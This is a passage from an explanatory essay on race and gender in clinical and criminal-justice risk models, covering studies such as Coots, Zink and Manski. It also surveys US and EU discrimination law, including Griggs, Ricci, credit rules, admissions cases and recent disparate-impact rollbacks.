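The gains are small because most people are far from the cutoff, and those whose decision changes are close to it. Failing to screen someone with a 2% risk has an expected cost of 0.4, or $40. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical benefit may not justify using race if, for example, doing so reduces patients' trust in doctors.

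*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) found the same pattern for other diseases. At least 95% of people would get the same decision with or without race in the model, whether about treatment to prevent heart disease or breast cancer or about screening for lung cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 units of net benefit per 10,000 people from including race, where one unit is the value, before costs, of treating or screening one person who has or would develop the disease. The study assumed the existing race-based models were accurate and averaged over race to remove it, so it doesn't show whether those models were accurate.

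The result changes when care is scarce. If only the half of Americans at highest risk could be screened for diabetes, the risk cutoff would be about 6%, and wrongly leaving out someone at that level would cost 3.2 units, or $320. In the later paper, Coots and colleagues imagined that only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could receive statins, which lower cholesterol. Under that limit, a model without race would gain Black patients 533 units per 10,000, and including race would add about 80 more.

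Guidelines have nevertheless moved away from using race here too. The American Heart Association has released equations for heart disease risk that leave race out, and a doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) welcomed new guidelines that do the same.

### When the records are worse for one group

A race term can also help when a feature is less reliable in one group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease normally raises a person's risk. Black participants were more likely than white participants not to know their family history, and 5.9% reported a relative with the disease, compared with 8.4% of white participants. Yet a slightly larger share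 of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

The researchers fitted one model without race and another with two extra terms, one for being Black and one that let family history count differently for Black participants. The table shows how many times higher the odds of cancer were for people who reported a family history:

| Model | Black participants | White participants |
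|---|---|---|
| Without race | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| With race | 1.02 | 1.80 |

The model without race therefore lowered its risk estimates too much for Black participants with no reported history. Including race raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. It also improved calibration in both groups, though the ranking of people by risk hardly changed.

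Missing family histories are a less certain explanation for the difference. Suppose a family history doubles someone's risk from 1% to 2%, 10% of people have one, and half of these histories are missing from the records. People with a recorded history still have a 2% risk, and the risk for everyone else rises only to 1.05%, so family history would remain a strong predictor. For it to predict almost nothing among Black participants, some recorded histories would probably also have to be wrong, or family history would have to matter less in this group for other reasons. Zink and colleagues found similar results when they coded family history and cancer in other ways. Whatever the cause, the race term improves the estimates as long as the records of who developed cancer are accurate.

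### Fairer predictions without better outcomes

The 2018 version of a calculator for urinary infections in young children gave Black children lower risk estimates, and recommended collecting urine with a catheter when the estimate reached 2%. In 2022 the developers replaced race with better information: the length of the fever and any previous infections.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared the two versions. The new one came significantly closer to equal opportunity, meaning that infected children in both groups had more similar chances of being flagged. It also changed many recommendations:

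| | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

But the expected value of the resulting care, on a scale based on what insurers and patients would pay, was almost identical, at 0.9504 for the old version and 0.9499 for the new one. The gap between the groups narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. This payment scale may miss much of what matters to a child, such as the discomfort of a catheter. Still, the study shows that a tool can come closer to meeting a constraint on error rates while patients' outcomes, as the researchers valued them, barely change.

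### The argument for using race

*Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) argues that doctors should use any information that improves predictions, including race. If patients are alike in everything a doctor observes except race, a doctor who ignores race has to give them all the treatment that is best for their average risk. A doctor who uses race can choose the best treatment for each group's risk, and can still give everyone the same treatment if that is better. Using race therefore can't make patients' expected health worse on average.

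The gain from using race is the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by their average benefit from the change. Suppose 75% of patients have a 1% risk of diabetes and 25% have a 2% risk. Their average risk is 1.25%, so a doctor who ignores race screens none of them. A doctor who uses race screens the second group. If those patients benefit by 0.4 on average, the gain across all patients is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 per patient. Both factors are usually small, which is why Coots and colleagues found such small gains.

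The proof makes three assumptions that matter in practice:

- Doctors know the true risk in each group.
- The outcome is the one that patients care about, and not a biased substitute such as the costs in the health-cost algorithm.
- Treating one patient doesn't affect the others.

The 1999 kidney equation, with 187 Black patients behind its race term, shows how the first assumption can be doubtful. Transplants violate the third.

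### The argument against, and the replies

Vyas and her co-authors accept that developers of race-adjusted tools followed a defensible statistical method, but they argue that a correlation between race and an outcome isn't enough to justify including race in a tool. They think racial differences in outcomes more often come from the effects of racism than from genes, and that adjusting for race can then build the inequity into future care. For example, a widely used American calculator estimates Black women's risk of bone fracture at less than half that of white women with the same risk factors, which might delay Black women's treatment.

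They also object to the categories. A calculator for birth after a caesarean lowered the estimated chance of a successful vaginal birth for Black and for Hispanic women, with no guidance for women who are both. They propose asking whether the evidence for a race term is robust, whether it has a plausible causal mechanism, and whether it would relieve or worsen health inequities.

Manski and colleagues answer that a predictor doesn't need to be a cause, or even a biological category, to be useful. They think opponents should explain why doctors may use other characteristics but not race, and why the social benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm to patients. They also think society should tackle the causes of unequal health before people fall ill, while doctors should do the best they can for patients as they are. They cite a reply by the developers of the fracture calculator, who say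 that accurate risk estimates let people see which groups are undertreated.

In an article in The EDU Ledger, David Jones, one of Vyas's co-authors, responded that race-based tools apply facts about populations to individuals in a "simple-minded way". He also worried that doctors who use race support the idea that race is biologically real. Jessica Cerdeña, another critic, said that the model was too far from clinical practice to be usable and did not specify how doctors should determine a patient's race. Manski and Mullahy replied that race would be needed only until better measures of genes and environments were available. Jones was sceptical because people had been promising such measures for 20 years.

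The two sides agree more than they appear to in their exchange. One tool for diagnosing kidney stones gave Black patients a lower score, but a later study found that race did not predict stones, so Manski and colleagues would have no reason to keep race in that tool either. In the diabetes and colorectal cancer studies, including race would direct more screening to groups that the model without race underserved, so it might pass the third test of Vyas and colleagues. They still disagree about race terms that are accurate but reduce care for a disadvantaged group. The critics' position on those terms resembles Hellman's argument against compounding injustice, and showing that a term is accurate does not rebut that argument.

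### Women's risk of reoffending

In criminal justice, the best-known group-specific tools concern gender. Women reoffend less often than men with similar ages, criminal records and histories of drug use. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that across the whole COMPAS scale, a woman's score meant about the same risk as a man's score two points lower, so a woman's seven was equivalent to about a man's five. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men.

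Suppose 80 of 100 defendants with a certain record are men, and 60% of the men and 50% of the women reoffend. A gender-neutral model estimates a 58% chance of reoffending for everyone, which is two points too low for the men and eight points too high for the women. The error is larger for women because there are fewer of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that a court that considered gender could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. They base this on a calculation from past records, not on results observed after a court changed its tool.

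Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools. In State v. Loomis (2016), a male defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that considering gender at sentencing violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument because it found that using gender promotes accuracy and so benefits the justice system, "including defendants". The court did not decide whether the practice violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but it wrote that including gender for the sake of accuracy serves institutions and defendants "rather than a discriminatory purpose".

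This reasoning depends on WYSIWYG for gender. The records show only rearrests, so some of the difference could arise because police catch a smaller share of the women who reoffend than of the men. For men and women with a score of seven to reoffend equally often, at least one in six women with that score would have to reoffend without being arrested, even if police caught every man who reoffended. That is possible, and the court's argument about accuracy doesn't rule it out.

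### Trusted labels and scarce goods

The disputes were about different parts of the prediction, and the decisions shared out different things:

| Case | What people trusted | What they disputed | What the decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Directly measured GFR | What creatinine means in each group | Each patient's care, and scarce donor kidneys |
| Lung function | The volume of air | What counts as healthy | Mainly each patient's care |
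| Diabetes | Blood tests | Whether small gains justify using race | Each patient's care |
| Colorectal cancer | Cancer diagnoses | The records of family history | Each patient's care |
| Reoffending | Rearrest, at least for gender | Whether a court may use gender | The defendant's freedom |

*Predictably unequal* distinguishes "polar" from "non-polar" decisions, which helps to explain why some of these cases caused more trouble than others. In a polar decision, such as whether to jail someone or give them a donor kidney, one result is clearly better for the person. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to take a statin, the person mainly needs an accurate estimate. Kidney function estimates were used for both kinds of decision, so a Black patient could want a low estimate for the transplant list and a high one for chemotherapy.

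Manski's argument is strongest when the decision is non-polar and the outcomes are trusted, but Coots and colleagues found that race adds little in these cases. Race can add much more when treatment is scarce. But giving one patient a place then takes it from another, so a hospital has to justify its rule to the patient who loses out as well as show that its predictions are accurate.

Because researchers could measure kidney function directly, they could look for a better predictor than race. Cystatin C may serve the intended purpose of the race term in kidney estimates without requiring anyone to decide which patients are Black. No comparable measurement exists for offending, so courts that want accurate estimates for women must still choose between using gender and accepting a known error.

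## What does the law allow?

In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin court considered whether using gender violated due process. Most disputes over group-specific rules instead involve discrimination law. In the United States, its two main doctrines are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. As the law firm Potomac Law explains, an employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate, unless business necessity justifies the practice. Even then, a worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative that would serve its needs.

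Lipton and colleagues' terms "treatment disparity" and "impact disparity" resemble the legal terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", but they describe only a rule and its results. An employer who rewards short hair in order to keep women out commits disparate treatment with a group-blind rule. A lender who gives older applicants extra points for their age creates a treatment disparity, but American law allows it. Showing an impact disparity is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. If the university were hiring, its acceptance rates of 70% and 30% would fail the four-fifths guideline, but its single cutoff could still be lawful if it predicted something the job required.

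The Supreme Court established the disparate-impact doctrine in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act made that illegal, the company began to require a high school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests for the better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men but only 12% of Black men had finished high school. The Court ruled that the company could not use such requirements unless they were related to job performance. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that the doctrine later spread to housing and credit. In 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

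Griggs therefore limits group-blind rules. It also requires employers to ask whether a test measures what the job needs, which is a question about the construct. But employers often answer it by comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings, so an unfair test can pass this check if the supervisors are biased.

### The ban on within-group scoring

In the 1980s, many American employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average than others, so the offices converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else).

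At the university, an estimate of 0.6 is at the 30th percentile in group A but the 70th in group B. If the university admits applicants by percentile, it accepts the same top share of each group, so within-group scoring produces demographic parity through group-specific thresholds.

In 1989 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended that the offices keep adjusting scores. It reasoned in *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by Hartigan and Wigdor, that the test predicted job performance only modestly and that its mistakes fell more heavily on minority workers who could do the job well. This reasoning resembles the argument for equal opportunity.

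The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This clearly bans group-specific thresholds, and it also seems to ban separate scoring formulas, even if they predict better. If a hiring test scored everyone in group B 10 points too low, the employer could not add 10 points to the scores of B alone, and would have to repair or replace the test.

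Courts have been more flexible about physical tests. In Bauer v. Lynch (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It ruled that an employer may set different numbers if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both sexes.

### Changing a selection after seeing the results

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates. None of the Black candidates scored high enough for the positions then vacant. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued.

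In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the city had committed disparate treatment by discarding exam results because of their racial effect. An employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A gap in pass rates is not enough. The city also needed evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had rejected an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

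The exams and the decision to discard them both treated everyone alike, so Ricci shows that disparate treatment can occur without any treatment disparity in the rule. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

### Race, sex and age in credit scoring

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act through rules called Regulation B. The current text of the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any part of a credit transaction. This rules out using different models or cutoffs for groups defined by these traits, however accurate they are.

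Age is an exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as age doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. If the system gives points for age, people aged 62 or over must receive at least as many as the most favoured younger group.

Lenders may use separate classifiers for different age groups. One scorecard could cover applicants under 30 and another everyone else, each with its own predictive features. The CFPB doesn't treat a scorecard as scoring age if it covers a wide age range that includes older people. If a lender uses a separate scorecard with a narrower age range for older people, it must ensure that the system doesn't penalise them as a class.

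The law thus allows some inaccuracy to protect older borrowers. If applicants over 62 defaulted more often than younger people with the same finances, the lender could not lower their scores for that reason, but it could raise their scores if they defaulted less often.

### Race in university admissions

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against admissions systems at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered applicants' race. The majority objected that places are limited, so favoring some applicants disadvantages others. It also found the universities' goals too vague for a court to measure. The ruling applies to public universities under the Constitution, and to private universities that receive federal money under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act.

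If A and B are racial groups, the university can't lower its cutoff for B to achieve demographic parity or diversity. It probably also can't use group membership to estimate each applicant's chance of graduating or to correct for graduates missing from B's records, although the Court did not discuss either use. It can consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, as long as it judges the applicant as an individual.

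American rules on the use of race in hiring tests, credit and admissions come closest to what Hunter and Schmidt called qualified individualism. They prohibit most thresholds designed for parity, as well as the most accurate version of the single-threshold rule, which uses race in the estimate.

### Is it safer to use group membership only in training?

A model that uses race during training but not when it scores people gives the same score to applicants who differ only in race. This makes it easier to defend than separate thresholds, especially in employment, where the 1991 ban applies to altering test results.

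Hayden v. County of Nassau (1999) supports this approach. A New York county gave a police entrance exam with 25 parts and, after analysing the results, counted only nine, partly to reduce the harm to Black candidates. It scored everyone the same way, and a federal appeals court found neither intentional discrimination nor an illegal adjustment of scores. In a later case, a Virginia school board replaced an admissions test with a policy that reserved places at a selective high school for the top students at each middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. An appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

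But neither case involved an algorithm trained to equalise acceptance rates, and a group-blind rule can still be illegal if its purpose is discriminatory. The risk is clearest in lending, where the CFPB's current commentary treats neutral criteria as discriminatory if they are proxies for protected traits and a lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those traits. That could include a model trained to reward features typical of a disadvantaged group, like the algorithm in Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation, which rewarded long hair.

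The legal risk therefore depends partly on why developers use the data in training. Checking whether a model works equally well in each group carries less risk than penalising the model until its acceptance rates match. Replacing medical costs with illness as the label, as in the health-cost algorithm, is safer still, because the new model doesn't need race at any stage, although researchers need data on race to discover the problem.

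The search for less discriminatory alternatives is harder to classify, because a company can't compare the impact of two models without knowing people's groups. *Fairness vs Performance* links this search to the best attainable trade-off between a decision maker's goals and fairness. But that trade-off includes group-specific thresholds, and an employer can't lawfully use different cutoffs for different groups on a hiring test. A proper comparison would use the best group-blind rule, which may be much less accurate.

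### Does race-aware design count as disparate treatment?

Legal scholars disagree about how far the law lets designers consider race. Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that much of what designers do to remove bias isn't disparate treatment. No applicant is entitled to a particular model, so someone who would have done better under a biased version hasn't lost anything they had a right to. Designers always choose among data, labels and features, and in Kim's view, considering race to avoid an unfair choice doesn't amount to preferring one race. Ricci is different because the firefighters had already taken the exam and relied on its rules.

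In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman argues that using race as an input to a model is not always disparate treatment. American law does not ban all racial classification. For example, police may use a suspect description that includes race. Hellman distinguishes using race to decide how to interpret other information from setting different cutoffs by race. This distinction would allow separate models for different racial groups if they share a cutoff.

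Jason Bent argues in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) that imposing a race-aware fairness constraint is probably disparate treatment, since the designer deliberately changes people's results because of race. But he thinks it can be lawful as affirmative action. In 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court allowed employers to correct marked imbalances in their workforces through voluntary plans, if the plans were temporary and did not unduly harm other workers.

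In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang are more pessimistic about the constitutional position. They compare fairness adjustments to a University of Michigan policy that gave minority applicants 20 extra points, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2003. They see a better model in cases on government contracts, where a public body may use race to remedy discrimination that it took part in, provided it has strong evidence of the discrimination and the remedy is proportionate.

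The 2023 ruling weakens Hellman's argument for race as an input, at least in admissions. It did not overrule the employment cases that Bent relies on, and it still allows remedies for specific, identified discrimination, as Ho and Xiang propose. But the evidence for their approach is hard to get. In Yeom and Tschantz's terms, an institution would have to estimate how much of the observed gap is not real and how much of that distortion it caused itself. For example, a large gap could be the result of bad schools, which would not give a university a legal reason to use race.

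Kim's argument is strongest when designers fix a bad label or feature, since nobody's score then depends on race. It is weaker when they choose features as proxies for race. Supporters and critics of the Griggs doctrine also disagree over this distinction. If considering racial effects were always disparate treatment, employers could hardly comply with a law that requires them to avoid unjustified racial effects.

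### The campaign against disparate-impact liability

President Trump adopted the critics' position in April 2025 with the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order describes disparate-impact liability as unconstitutional because it creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination and all but requires "racial balancing". It tells federal agencies to give enforcement low priority and to review existing rules, cases and court settlements. Civil rights groups reply in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* that the order fundamentally misunderstands the law. Calling the presumption "nearly insurmountable" is hard to justify because employers can use the business-necessity defence, but fear of lawsuits can still push them towards matching rates, as it did in New Haven.

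Agencies have since removed disparate-impact liability from their regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) did so effective December 10, and argued in the Federal Register (2025) that the old provisions went beyond the statute, which forbids intentional discrimination. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed on June 11 and the federal health department (HHS) on July 23. The Department of Education (2026) published its rule on July 24. These changes have a large practical effect because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the Title VI impact regulations.

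HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the Justice Department's rule is in tension with guidance from July 2025, in which the attorney general recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

In September 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a judge had permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain Title VI disparate impact requirements against Louisiana entities.

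In lending, the change reversed a policy that, according to NCLC, a consumer law organisation, dated from 1977. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) still applied Griggs to decisions about creditworthiness. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the new rule, which the agency issued on April 22, 2026:

- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.
- The ban on discouraging applicants covers statements of an intention to discriminate, and no longer those that merely create a negative impression.
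- Special purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged borrowers, can't use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who is eligible.

The last change closes one of the few routes by which a lender could openly apply a different rule to a racial group.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27 over its new fair-lending rule. They claim the agency exceeded its authority, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders check their compliance with fair-lending law. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect on July 21. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* incorporates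 amendments effective on that date. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, filed in Massachusetts on October 29.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and disparate impact remains part of Title VII. As of December 2026, an American employer has less reason to fear a federal investigation over unequal results, but workers can still sue over them and win. The employer also still can't use different cutoffs for different groups to avoid such a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact too.

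### Clinical decision tools

In medicine, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applies it to tools that support decisions about patients' care. The regulation doesn't ban race, sex or age as inputs. Healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use such inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one, according to the copy of the regulation on the website CustomsMobile. HHS explains in a letter that the duty to identify these tools is ongoing and that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps.

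A hospital could therefore keep race in a diabetes model if it had good reason to think this improved care. A kidney equation that delayed Black patients' transplants would be harder to defend. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it would not have covered the health-cost algorithm, which did not use race. The regulation's general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools.

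This regulation is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. In June, HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force. Its July announcement concerned the Title VI regulations and some old vocational education guidelines, and did not mention any change to the rule on clinical tools.

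### Direct and indirect discrimination in the European Union

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Unlike disparate treatment, it doesn't require intent. Institutions can justify it only under specific exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An institution can justify such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

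Direct discrimination can be illegal even when it's based on an accurate prediction. A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let countries make exceptions where reliable data showed that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged this, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since December 21, 2012, insurers have had to offer new customers prices that don't depend on sex. In 1978, the US Supreme Court had similarly ruled that an employer couldn't make women contribute more to a workplace pension because women live longer on average.

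Test-Achats bars insurers from using sex as an input to the price or as a reason for a separate price formula. It doesn't require men and women to pay the same on average. According to European Commission guidance, car insurers may still charge more for powerful engines even if more men drive them, as long as engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

The law also limits group-specific thresholds that help a disadvantaged group. EU law permits "positive action", but in Abrahamsson (2000) the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could require a university to appoint a woman over a better-qualified man. Employers can prefer the underrepresented sex when candidates have equal or nearly equal merits, as long as they assess each person individually. This would not allow them to automatically accept applicants who score 0.4 from one group while rejecting those who score 0.6 from another.

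Developers can't detect many biases without sensitive data, but EU data protection law generally restricts processing information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation (though not sex or age). Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and university admissions. They could process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the data and delete them once they had corrected the bias.

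The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, kept the strict necessity test but extended the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems developed by others. It gives European developers a clearer legal basis than American ones have for using group membership in training. But it covers only the processing of the data, so correcting a bias by giving each ethnic group its own cutoff could still be direct discrimination.
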